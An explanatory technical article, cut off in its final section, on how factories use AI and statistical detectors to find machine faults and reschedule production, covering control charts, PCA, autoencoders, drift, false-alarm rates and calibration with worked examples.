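# AI fault detection and production rescheduling in factories: how they work, how they fail and what oversight they need

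## How a factory is controlled, monitored and scheduled

A fault is a condition that prevents a machine, process or product from doing what it should, such as a worn bearing or a cracked casting. AI detection software analyses measurements from the production line to detect or predict faults. Rescheduling means changing which job runs on which machine, and when, after production has begun. People did both long before AI, using fixed alarm limits, inspection rounds and planning boards. AI can make both faster and link them, so that an alarm at one machine leads to a new production plan within seconds or minutes. In advisory operation, the AI proposes an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop operation, the AI's decision takes effect without a person approving it first.

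### From the sensor to the business plan

Engineers usually describe the layers of factory software with ISA-95, a standard for connecting a company's business systems to the systems that control its machines. The table follows *ISA-95 Summary*, which the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data-exchange standards, wrote for its users. The time scale for level 1 comes from *MES architecture ISA-95 implementation 2026* (2026), a guide by TeepTrak, which sells factory-monitoring software.

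| Level | What happens there | Typical systems | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process | Spindles, ovens, conveyors | Continuous |
| 1 | Sensing and actuating | Temperature and vibration sensors, motors, valves | Milliseconds |
| 2 | Automatic control | PLCs, distributed control systems | Under a second |
| 3 | Running production, maintenance, quality checks and stock | MES, detailed scheduling, data historians | Seconds to days |
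| 4 | Business planning | Enterprise resource planning | Days to months |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that directly runs a machine. In a short, repeating cycle, it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the motors and valves. If a temperature passes a fixed limit, the PLC can stop the motor before any higher-level software receives the reading.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software sits above the PLCs and gives operators screens for watching the process, acknowledging alarms and changing settings. The OPC Foundation places it at level 3 and the trade magazine Control Global places it at level 2, but in practice it spans both. The manufacturing execution system (MES) releases jobs to the floor and tracks them. A data historian stores timestamped measurements from the levels below. At the top, enterprise resource planning software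 handles orders and stock and sets the basic production schedule.

At level 3, "real time" means that information arrives a few seconds after the event on the shop floor, but at level 4 it can mean a few hours after the end of the shift.

Detection software uses data from levels 1 and 2. It usually runs at level 3, next to the historian and the maintenance records, or on a small computer beside the machine when it must respond within seconds. Scheduling software also runs at level 3, between the business system that lists what to make this week and the PLCs that control the machines. A rescheduling program therefore changes the order of work and does not normally drive a motor. A bad schedule wastes hours, but a bad PLC program can damage a machine in under a second. AI has begun to reach PLC programming too. On 3 December 2026 the automation supplier Rockwell Automation (2026) announced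 an agent that writes PLC code on a computer inside the plant, though it presented this as a demonstration.

### A plant with two machines

A plant with two machines, M1 and M2, and three jobs, A, B and C, is enough to show what a schedule does. Each job goes through M1 and then M2, and each machine handles one job at a time. The planner has chosen the order B, A, C.

| Job | Hours needed on M1 | Hours needed on M2 | M1 works on it | M2 works on it |
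|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 4 | hour 0 to 2 | hour 2 to 6 |
| A | 3 | 2 | hour 2 to 5 | hour 6 to 8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | hour 5 to 9 | hour 9 to 10 |

The makespan, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, is 10 hours. No order can finish sooner, because M1 takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 hours to process the three jobs, and the last of them then needs at least one hour on M2. The order C, A, B takes 13 hours.

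M1 works without a break until hour 9, so every hour it loses before then delays the whole plan by an hour. M2 is idle from hour 8 to hour 9 while it waits for C, so it can lose one hour before then without delaying the plan.

### One overheating bearing

Suppose a bearing in M1 begins to run hot. A sensor on the housing measures the rise in temperature without using AI.

The next step is the alarm. In the oldest arrangement, a PLC or the supervisory software compares the reading with a fixed limit, such as 90°C. A machine-learning detector can take over this step and often raise the alarm sooner. It is a program fitted to recorded data, such as several months of readings from the machine in normal running. It scores how far each new set of readings departs from that record and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that an engineer has set. If the bearing normally runs at 60°C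 at a given speed and load, a reading of 75°C under the same conditions gets a high score, although it is still 15 degrees below the fixed limit. The reading is an anomaly, meaning that it differs from what the detector has learned as normal, whether or not anything is wrong. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of faults instead, and others estimate how long a part will last.

Somebody then has to find out why the bearing is hot. It may lack grease, the shaft may be out of line, the job may be too heavy for the machine, or the sensor may be broken. When a machine stalled at Rockwell's site in Singapore, an engineering assistant used to search hundreds of pages of manuals for the error code and its fix. Technicians there now have an AI assistant that draws on the manuals, production data and their colleagues' expertise, according to Lim (2026), in *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with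 decades of shop floor know-how*, a feature on Microsoft's website.

A language-model agent can do more of the diagnosis by itself. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write code. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. The model receives the alarm, requests the maintenance records, reads them, requests the vibration data, and continues until it produces a diagnosis or an action. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) has published a reference design for such agents on a circuit-board assembly line. The agents take an alert from an inspection camera, order a second inspection, send the board to rework by robot and write a report on the cause.

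After the diagnosis, the planner decides what to do with the jobs. M1 can stop at once or finish its current job at lower speed. The waiting jobs can stay where they are, change places or go to another machine if the plant has a suitable one. A reinforcement-learning policy can make these choices. The policy is a function that takes the state of the shop (which machines are running, which jobs are waiting and when each is due) and returns the next assignment. A training program develops the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulation. It tries assignments over many simulated shifts, scores each result with a numerical reward, such as minus one point for every hour of delay, and adjusts the policy towards the choices that scored well. Once trained, the policy can return an assignment in a fraction of a second. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes versions that use a digital twin,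 a simulation of the plant that is kept up to date with live data. Factories also reschedule jobs using mathematical optimisation and dispatching rules, which are simple rules such as "shortest job first".

Last, workers and machines carry out the new plan. The MES releases the jobs in their new order, the PLCs load the matching programs, and people or vehicles bring the material and change the tools. Software can already issue all these instructions, and mobile robots can do some of the carrying, but a mechanic still has to replace the bearing.

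AI can take over every decision between the first high temperature reading and the new job list. A detector outputs a number or a label, and a scheduling policy picks from a fixed list of moves that its designers chose. An agent can make any request that its tools accept, so it is the most flexible of these programs and the hardest to test in advance.

### What a stoppage costs

Most estimates of the cost of downtime come from companies that sell products to reduce it. In November 2026, NVIDIA opened the announcement of its factory design with an estimate that downtime costs an average large plant $253 million a year. The figure comes from Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), a brochure for its predictive-maintenance software, Senseye.

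Siemens took its data from 181 online interviews with maintenance, engineering and IT staff at large companies between April 2019 and March 2023, or about 45 for each of the four sectors it covered. It reports that the average plant has 25 unplanned stoppages a month and loses 27 hours to them, which is about 65 minutes per stoppage. That does not quite match its figure of 81 minutes for production to resume, up from 49 minutes in 2019. Siemens attributes the slower recovery to the loss of skilled maintenance workers, late spare parts, and the easy problems having already been solved.

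Losses also vary widely around the average. A large car plant loses $695 million a year, a plant in heavy industry $59 million, and a maker of fast-moving consumer goods just over $10 million. Siemens counts the revenue from goods the plant failed to make as a loss, although a stopped line uses no material and can sometimes catch up later. Siemens extrapolated its best-known total, $1.4 trillion a year for the world's 500 biggest companies, from the same interviews, using public counts of plants and employees.

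A larger survey of 3,215 maintenance leaders, commissioned by the engineering company ABB in 2023, put the cost of downtime at $125,000 an hour for a typical industrial business, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *The cost of unplanned downtime due to inefficient maintenance practices*. The Siemens average is roughly $780,000 an hour, six times as much, probably in part because Siemens interviewed mainly large manufacturers. Like Siemens, ABB sells to the factories these estimates describe.

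The cost per minute of downtime matters more than the global total when choosing between advisory and closed-loop operation. Siemens puts the cost of downtime at $2.3 million an hour for a large car plant, so responding ten minutes faster saves about $380,000. For a consumer goods plant, at $36,000 an hour, it saves $6,000. A false alarm that stops the car plant for ten minutes also costs about $380,000.

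### How many factories use AI for this

Nobody has a reliable count of the factories that use AI to detect faults or reschedule production. Official surveys mostly ask whether a company uses AI at all, so a "yes" could refer to a chatbot in the sales office or a fault detector on a machine spindle.

The closest official figures are for the EU, where 10.6% of manufacturers with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2024. Only 2.8% used it to optimise production, which includes predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. The manufacturing chapter of the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these figures and notes that finer data by task are lacking. Use has grown since. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a compilation of EU statistics, gives 17.3% for manufacturers.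 It dates the figure to 2024, but that conflicts with the OECD's number, so the year is probably 2025. Marketing and sales were the most common use.

American figures support the same conclusion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all firms used AI in early May 2026. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an analysis of the census data by the software vendor Digit, puts the share of manufacturers at 13.9% in February. The growth claimed in that title is unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function". Using the same survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that production is among the functions where firms are least likely to use AI.

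Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question and on who answers. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory census survey of about 28,500 factories and found that 22.8% used some AI in 2021, a higher share than Digit reports for manufacturing firms five years later. The share was far lower when they weighted it by how intensively each plant used AI.

Fault prediction is the best established of these uses. Almost half of the large companies that Siemens interviewed had a predictive-maintenance team, though such a team may not use AI. The Australian steelmaker BlueScope began piloting Siemens's predictive-maintenance software at one plant in 2022 and has since made it part of its wider operations, according to a Siemens press release. There is no comparable count for AI rescheduling.

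Language-model agents are newer, and most of the evidence on them is about trials. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, an October survey of the research, judge industrial use to be at an early stage and often tied to predefined workflows. NVIDIA offers its factory design under early access. A survey by the maintenance-software company MaintainX suggests wider use. Among organisations that have deployed AI, 59% have agents "in use or being tested", according to Industry Today's *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor*, but that figure does not separate trials from systems in daily use. In the same survey, 45% of maintenance teams reported as much unplanned downtime as a year earlier, and 34% reported more.

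## What a fault detector detects

A fault detector raises an alarm when it finds an anomaly, which can come from a fault or a process shift. A process shift is a legitimate or gradual change in normal operation, such as a new product, a new batch of material or a worn tool.

An anomaly is a mismatch between a plant's data and a model. A fault or process shift in the plant can cause an anomaly, but either can also occur without causing one. An alarm alone therefore doesn't show whether a fault, a process shift or neither caused it.

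### Three hard cases

A cold rolling mill thins steel strip by passing it between rolls. Each new grade or thickness needs different forces, speeds and motor currents. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, used a simulator based on measurements from a real steel company. The first 8,000 of the 10,000 samples in their stream came from the mill's main product. Four blocks of 500 followed: a rare product, that same rare product with a bearing failing on the second rolling stand, and two more rare products. Four standard detectors, trained only on the main product, tended to flag the healthy new products as well as the failing bearing. Motor current and torque had moved away from their usual values in both cases, and the detectors had no other information to tell them apart.

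A planned shutdown causes the same confusion in data from a working plant. The Blayais nuclear power station in France draws its cooling water through filters, and dead leaves from the rivers can clog them and force a reactor to shut down automatically. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly records of filter pressure, wind, water level and river flow from the site. Clogging had shut down a reactor 20 times, in six periods. Most detectors found the two periods with obvious clusters of events, but few found the isolated events.

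Many of the detectors also raised the same false alarms. Two were in July 2012 and July 2013, when the operator, EDF, had scheduled a shutdown of reactor 1. Another, in March 2007, coincided with high river flow and a spring tide, which together bring leaves to the water intakes. Staff may have acted in time to prevent a shutdown. If so, the detectors correctly signalled danger, even though their alarms were counted as false. EDF does not use any of the 29 detectors operationally.

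Tool wear is harder to classify because it begins as a process shift and ends as a fault. A drill that has made fifty holes is expected to cut differently from a new one, but the same wear later makes it jam. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) describes a detector that uses high-frequency sound and was tested on drills absent from its training data. The detector missed no failures in these tests. For a short-lived drill, the anomaly score stayed low for the first holes, then climbed gradually as the drill approached failure.

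The score climbed because the model stayed fixed. If engineers had refitted it every few holes, it would have compared each hole with others made by a drill almost as worn, and the score could have stayed low until the drill jammed. The detector here relies on drift away from the old data to reveal wear, whereas in the steel mill such drift was a nuisance.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method is the control chart. An engineer records a measurement during normal running, calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draws limits at μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. If the bearing in M1, the first machine in the two-machine plant, normally runs at 60°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the limits are 54°C and 66°C, and a reading of 75°C is far outside them. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about one healthy reading in 370 will also fall outside the limits, so a plant with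 thousands of sensors will get many false alarms.

Ford tests each finished transmission in a series of steps. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) applies a control-chart statistic to real factory data from each step. For one group of transmissions, the limit classed about 0.5% of samples as anomalous. Five of the transmissions listed in the paper exceeded the limit in at least one step, and the paper marks two of them as not worth flagging.

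Separate charts miss faults that show up only in the relationship between measurements. Multivariate monitoring deals with this by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal measurements vary together. The software first rescales each measurement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It keeps the r directions that account for most of the variation and calculates two statistics for each new set of readings:

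T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tᵣ²/λᵣ

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₚ − ẑₚ)²

Here t₁ is the position of the new readings along the first direction, and λ₁ is the variance in that direction during normal operation. z₁ to zₚ are the rescaled readings, and ẑ₁ to ẑₚ are their values rebuilt using only the r directions. T² is large when the readings vary together in the usual way but lie unusually far from their normal average. If they do not vary together in the usual way, Q, the residual statistic, is large.

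Suppose motor current and torque on M1 have a correlation of 0.9, and the software keeps only the direction in which both rise together, which has a variance of 1.9. If both readings are 2 standard deviations high, T² is 4.2 and Q is 0. If current is 2 standard deviations high and torque is 2 low, T² is 0 and Q is 8. With normally distributed data, limits each set to pass 99% of healthy readings would be 6.6 for T² and 0.66 for Q. The first pair of readings passes, but the second has a Q about twelve times the limit. Separate three-sigma charts for current and torque would have passed both pairs.

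*Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) uses 99% limits of this kind and labels a reading "faulty" if either statistic exceeds its limit, although strictly speaking the rule detects only an anomaly. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of AI agents for running chemical processes, confirms a fault only after three consecutive readings exceed a limit. This filters out brief glitches but delays the response by about a minute when readings are half a minute apart, as they are in its simulated training data.

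An autoencoder extends the idea behind Q to more complicated patterns. It is a neural network that compresses the readings x into a few numbers and rebuilds the readings from those numbers as x̂. Engineers train it on healthy data only, so it should rebuild healthy readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, s = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. A common alarm limit is the mean score on healthy data plus k standard deviations, often with k = 3.

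A change in load can raise the reconstruction error as much as a fault does. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, tested this on a laboratory motor with a broken rotor bar. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal sample higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

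After training only at no load and quarter load, the best autoencoder using one type of sensor had an AUC of 0.24 at full load, meaning it usually gave the healthy motor a higher fault score than a faulty one. The paper's own method, which rebuilds each type of measurement from the others, such as vibration from current, reached 0.61. That is still poor for a load at which a factory motor may run much of the time.

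Image inspection can work by comparing a product with stored examples of normal ones. In the version by Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, a pretrained network converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers, p. The software compares p with the stored lists c from normal products at nearby positions, and takes the smallest distance as the patch's score:

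s = min ‖p − c‖

The highest patch score becomes the score for the whole image, so one scratch is enough to reject a part. The method had an AUC of 0.97 on a standard set of 15 product types. Its AUC fell to 0.77 on a set that includes missing or wrongly arranged components, because each patch can look normal even when the whole image looks abnormal.

Most of these methods learn from healthy data because factories have few recorded faults. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compared 14 detectors on artificial data. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, methods trained on healthy data alone did best. With around 30 to 50, methods that also used the labelled faults improved sharply. Adding more healthy examples made little difference in most cases.

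### Predicting a fault before it happens

Remaining useful life is the time a part can keep working before it fails or crosses a limit. Engineers can estimate it by training a model on sensor histories from parts that ran until they failed. They can also track a measure of wear, h, and extend its trend to a failure limit, L. If the measure rises at a rate r, the remaining life is (L − h)/r.

Suppose vibration on M1 is 3.0 mm/s, the limit is 4.5 mm/s and vibration rises by 0.05 mm/s each hour. The estimated time to reach the limit is 1.5/0.05 = 30 hours. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.10, the range is 15 to 50 hours. M1 needs only nine hours for jobs B, A and C, so the planner can finish all three and replace the bearing afterwards. The estimate is imprecise but good enough for this decision. If M1 had 14 more hours of work waiting, it would need 23 hours in total, and the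 planner could not tell whether it would finish before vibration reached the limit.

The calculation assumes that wear continues at the same rate. A heavier job could increase that rate and running the machine more slowly could reduce it, so a new schedule can change the prediction it was based on.

It is also hard to say when a part stopped being healthy. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) treats the first 85% of each simulated aircraft engine's life as normal and the last 15% as degraded, a split it acknowledges is a rule of thumb. An alarm requires five consecutive high scores, which span about 2% of an engine's life. In the data with several operating conditions, the effects of those conditions remained the main source of error even after correction.

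### Detecting, locating and explaining a fault

Detecting a fault means establishing that something is wrong. Locating it means finding the faulty machine or part, and diagnosing it means finding the cause. Software that does one of these may not help with the others.

*Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, 2026) studies a working gas compressor with a two-megawatt motor. The compressor's monitoring system used simple thresholds and caught the damage only after vibration had been high for a couple of weeks. The paper's method looks for times when the data change, tests whether each change is larger than chance would explain, and then ranks the 18 process variables, such as temperatures and pressures, by how much each changed.

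When the damage began, the spread of one variable changed far more than that of any other, which pointed to the component it belonged to. This gives a technician a place to inspect, but the cause is still unknown. A large change can also appear downstream of the failing part. The analysis used past data and settings chosen by trial and error, so it does not show how early the method would have raised an alarm in live use.

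A rescheduler needs information on which machine is affected, how long it will be unavailable and what it can still do in the meantime. An alarm for the whole line is not enough, because in the two-machine plan M2 has an hour to spare and M1 has none.

The cause matters because it determines how long the machine has to stop. Greasing the bearing might take half an hour and replacing it six hours. If only the temperature sensor is broken, M1 can keep running, and moving its jobs elsewhere would disrupt the plan needlessly. The anomaly scores above don't include an estimate of repair time, so it has to come from a technician, a table of past repairs or a language-model agent.

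### Telling a failure from a process shift

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues added a second stage to distinguish new products from the failing bearing. When the data change, their software retrains a model on the new samples in batches of 50. It then calculates SHAP values, which show how much each measurement pushed the model's prediction up or down. For current and torque on the second stand, these values fell clearly during the bearing failure but not during the runs of healthy new products. An operator looks at the plots and decides whether the change comes from a fault or a new product.

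The software detected the four changes 10 to 50 samples after they happened and took longest to detect the bearing failure. When the researchers tried to automate the last step, their program also flagged torque on two other stands, probably in error. The retraining needs samples already labelled as normal or anomalous, which a plant may not have minutes after a changeover. The experiment covered one simulated failure and three new products, so it supports the method only as an aid to an operator.

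An older approach checks whether the process settles again. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses one set of statistics for the process's state and another for how that state is changing. After a normal change in operating conditions, the first set stayed in alarm but the second returned to normal, whereas both stayed in alarm during a real fault. The weakness is that automatic control can also steady a faulty process, for example by opening a valve further to make up for a leak. *OperAItor* includes the controllers' outputs among its 42 inputs so that such corrections show in the data.

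Statistical tests alone cannot show whether a change in the data comes from a fault. Witulska and colleagues found four significant changes in the compressor data. Three related to the damage and its repair, but the fourth came from a change in the control mode. Their test is good at removing changes that are only noise. In simulations, it cut the average error in the number of changes found from 46% to 2%. But the change in control mode had a real effect on the data, so the test did not remove it.

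The missing information is often elsewhere in the plant. The MES records when a new steel grade starts, and the maintenance calendar lists planned shutdowns. A detector connected to these records could switch models or hold back its alarms when conditions change. This works only for changes that somebody has recorded, and it creates a blind spot for any fault that begins during a changeover. Jensen and colleagues accept that risk by explicitly assuming that a machine that was healthy just before a change of load is still healthy just after it.

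### The dilemma of updating

Plants change over time, so a model that is never updated will eventually stop describing its plant accurately. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on recordings from a water-treatment testbed. With alarm limits based on the original normal data, four of five detectors flagged about 80% of later normal readings. An obvious remedy is to update the model as new data arrive.

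Detectors that update themselves are not reliably better than fixed ones. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fixed detectors with 10 that update themselves, on 17 collections of real data from industry, medicine and other fields. The fixed detectors scored 64% higher on average. On 75 recordings with strong drift, most updating detectors lost less accuracy than most fixed ones, and the best detectors in each group were almost equally accurate for three of four types of drift, but the most accurate detectors were still mostly fixed.

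This is partly because the updating methods are simpler and mostly look for single odd readings, while real faults often show up as odd sequences. The result is therefore stronger evidence against current updating methods than against updating itself.

Weatherly and Lin found something similar with images. They simulated gradual drift in pictures of magnetic tiles by distorting them more at each of ten steps. Their method, which stores new normal examples at every step, had an AUC of 0.93 under changes of colour and 0.89 under increasing blur. When the tiles appeared rotated, shifted or skewed, as they would under a misaligned camera, every method they tested did little better than guessing. At each step, the methods received new images that were known to be normal, but in a factory somebody would have to check that they were.

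If nobody checks the updates, a model may learn to treat a fault as normal. Shi and colleagues tested model updating on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, with simulated cyberattacks as the anomalies. Updates paused whenever alarms were unusually frequent. Even so, one detector's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.52, and a ten-hour attack was long enough for some updated models to learn it as normal.

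Average AUC was 0.75 without updates and 0.76 when the researchers updated every model. It rose to 0.81 when they updated only the models whose normal data looked badly out of date. However, they chose those models after seeing each complete recording, which a live system cannot do, and the selection rule did not work reliably on data from a batch chemical process. Attacks are also more abrupt than wear, so updates should absorb a slow fault into the normal data even more easily.

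A small calculation shows why. Jensen and colleagues use a gate: a new score s updates the running mean μ only if it lies below a limit that is no higher than the alarm limit. The update is

new μ = (1 − α) × old μ + α × s

where α sets the speed of adaptation. Apply the same rule to the bearing temperature, with a mean of 60°C, a standard deviation fixed at 2°C, an alarm at 6°C above the mean, a gate at 4°C above it and α = 0.1 per hour. Ignore random variation.

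| Bearing warms by | Fixed model | Updating model with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C an hour | Alarm at hour 7 | Gate closes at hour 5, alarm at hour 7 |
| 0.1°C an hour | Alarm just after hour 60, at 66°C | No alarm by hour 300, at 90°C |

In the slow case, the mean lags the temperature by at most about 1°C, so the gate stays open and the alarm limit rises with the fault. By hour 300 the alarm limit is about 95°C, so the old fixed limit of 90°C in the PLC would stop the machine first. The model treats as normal any warming slower than α times the gate's width, here 0.1 × 4 = 0.4°C an hour. With a smaller α, the detector catches slower faults but takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

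Other proposals have the same difficulty. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change of regime and retraining on the new normal data. This leaves the machine unmonitored for a while and assumes that the machine is healthy when the new data are collected. *An unsupervised kernel norm monitoring for fault detection* (2026) suggests retuning a detector when the mean shifts slowly and persistently without a sudden fault, but a failing bearing can cause the same kind of shift. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) offers some protection against intermittent faults by switching learned normal patterns on and off over time, so that the model does not learn the faults as normal.

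A simple safeguard is to keep the original model running beside the updated one. In the example, the original model's 66°C limit would still trigger an alarm just after hour 60. It would also trigger one after every legitimate change, so someone would have to inspect the bearing before accepting the new temperature as normal.

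## How often alarms are wrong

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, and its missed-fault rate is the share of faulty cases that it passes. Its precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to a real fault. Anyone deciding whether to stop a machine after an alarm needs to know the precision, which depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector.

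### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts a day and 0.1% of them are defective. A detector catches 95% of the defects and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good parts | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The precision is 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9), or about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms are false. Catching every defect would barely raise the precision, because 10 true alarms out of 109.9 is still about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms a day and raise the precision to 49%.

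In general, if a share p of the parts is faulty, the detector catches a share c of those, and the false-alarm rate is f:

precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Wheat and colleagues list public datasets from real production, including one from a Bosch line where 0.6% of nearly 1.2 million parts were defective. At that rate, the detector in the example would have a precision of 36%. On a test set that is half faulty, like the one in their simulations, its precision would be 99%. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a line where faults are much rarer.

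The missed-fault rate is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate because staff check the parts that are flagged but not the ones that pass. In the example, the detector misses one defect every two days among almost 20,000 passed parts. Tests before installation rarely include enough faults to measure the rate precisely. If a detector catches 19 of 20 known faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%.

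Machine monitoring also produces many false alarms because it takes so many readings. A three-sigma control chart gives one false alarm per 370 healthy readings, so one hundred charts, each read once a minute, give 100 × 60 / 370 ≈ 16 false alarms an hour, or about 390 a day. SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, a software manual, repeats a statistician's warning that such probabilities are not very accurate, because real readings may be neither normally distributed nor independent. Dependence between readings makes the alarms come in bursts without changing the average, but the average rises if extreme readings are more common than in a normal distribution.

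NIST, the US standards institute, calls the usual limit arbitrary and says the choice of limit depends on how much risk the managers will accept. Widening the limits to 4.5 standard deviations would cut the false alarms from 390 a day to about one. It would also raise the upper limit for the bearing in M1 from 66°C to 69°C, so if the bearing warmed by 0.1°C an hour, the alarm would come after about 90 hours instead of 60.

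A detector can miss most readings from a lasting fault and still catch the fault within minutes, because each new reading is another chance to raise an alarm. Suppose the bearing settles at 64°C and the limit is 66°C. Each reading then has a 16% chance of raising an alarm, so the missed-fault rate per reading is 84%. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the average wait for an alarm as 1/(1 − missed-fault rate), which is about six readings in this example if the readings are independent.

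### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, which summarises performance over every possible threshold, whereas a plant has to choose one.

Wheat and colleagues built two simulated problems for which they could calculate the best possible detector. Its AUC was 99% in both. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 7.4% of faults in the first problem and 15% in the second.

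The gap can be much larger with real products. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of eight image detectors so that each missed 2% of defective parts, then counted how many good parts passed. On images from a real production line with more than 20 types of defect, the detector PatchCore had an AUC of 0.880 but passed only 16.5% of good parts and would have sent the other 83.5% for inspection. MMR had a slightly lower AUC of 0.876 but passed 27.6%, so choosing the detector with the higher AUC would have given inspectors more work.

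Many benchmarks are also easier than production. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUC of 0.99 for PatchCore on a standard set of laboratory images and 0.71 on images of aircraft engine blades in which the background, lighting and viewpoint changed. Part of that gap comes from the different objects and defects, but comparisons within the engine-blade set confirm that a change of viewpoint makes detection substantially worse. Varied conditions cause problems even if the detector ranks images well within each condition. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) points out that a plant usually applies the same threshold to every image, so a good part in poor light may get a higher anomaly score than a defective part in good light.

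### Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate

Engineers can limit the false-alarm rate using only normal parts, without knowing how the detector's scores are distributed. The simplest way is to score some normal parts that the detector did not train on and set the alarm threshold at the highest score.

Suppose the plant wants at most 1% of normal parts to trigger an alarm. Consider the 1% of all normal parts with the highest scores. If at least one of them is in the sample, the threshold is high enough. The method fails only if the sample contains none of them. Each part has a 0.99 chance of falling outside the top 1%, so the chance that all m do is 0.99ᵐ if the parts are independent. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

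0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The plant therefore needs at least 299 normal parts. The next table gives the sample sizes that Deng (2026) calculated for other limits in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*. The last two columns apply each limit to the plant with 10,000 parts a day, assuming the detector still catches 95% of defects.

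| Limit on false-alarm rate | Normal parts needed | False alarms a day at the limit | Precision at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 999 | 1% |
| 5% | 59 | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 149 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 49% |

With the minimum sample of 299 parts, the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 300, well below the 1% limit. The threshold is therefore usually higher than necessary, and the detector misses more faults. With 473 parts, the threshold can be lowered to the second-highest score and still meet the 1% limit.

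A weaker guarantee on the false alarm rate needs fewer normal parts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a method that compares each new part's score with the scores of a sample of normal parts and flags the new part if few of them scored as high. Limiting false alarms to 1% this way takes only 99 normal parts, but the limit holds on average over all the samples a plant might have drawn, so the rate with its actual sample could be higher.

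Deng tested the 95% guarantee in August 2026 on images of real production defects, using 150 normal images and a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The rate averaged between 4.8% and 6.8% across nine combinations of detector and imaging method. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs reached 12.3%, an occasional failure that a 95% guarantee allows for.

The limit does not cover missed faults. The nine combinations caught between 9% and 71% of small defects. One of the best had an AUC of 0.974 but missed 29% of these defects. When Deng repeated the test with different normal images, this combination's catch rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, although its AUC hardly changed.

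Some correct alarms may also be luck, because precision counts an alarm on a defective part as correct even if the detector reacted to something else in the image. In 230 of 378 alarms on defective parts, the area that raised the score overlapped the defect, but in eight of the nine combinations, Deng could not show that the overlap was better than chance.

The guarantee also requires the sample to represent future production. 299 consecutive parts from one batch are less representative than 299 parts from different batches and shifts. Deng recommends considering recalibration after a change of camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. Without recalibration, the false-alarm rate can be far above the limit, as it was with the outdated alarm limits at the water-treatment testbed.

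### From the simulator to the plant

Most published detection rates for industrial processes come from simulators. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on simulated data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, and on real data from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium.

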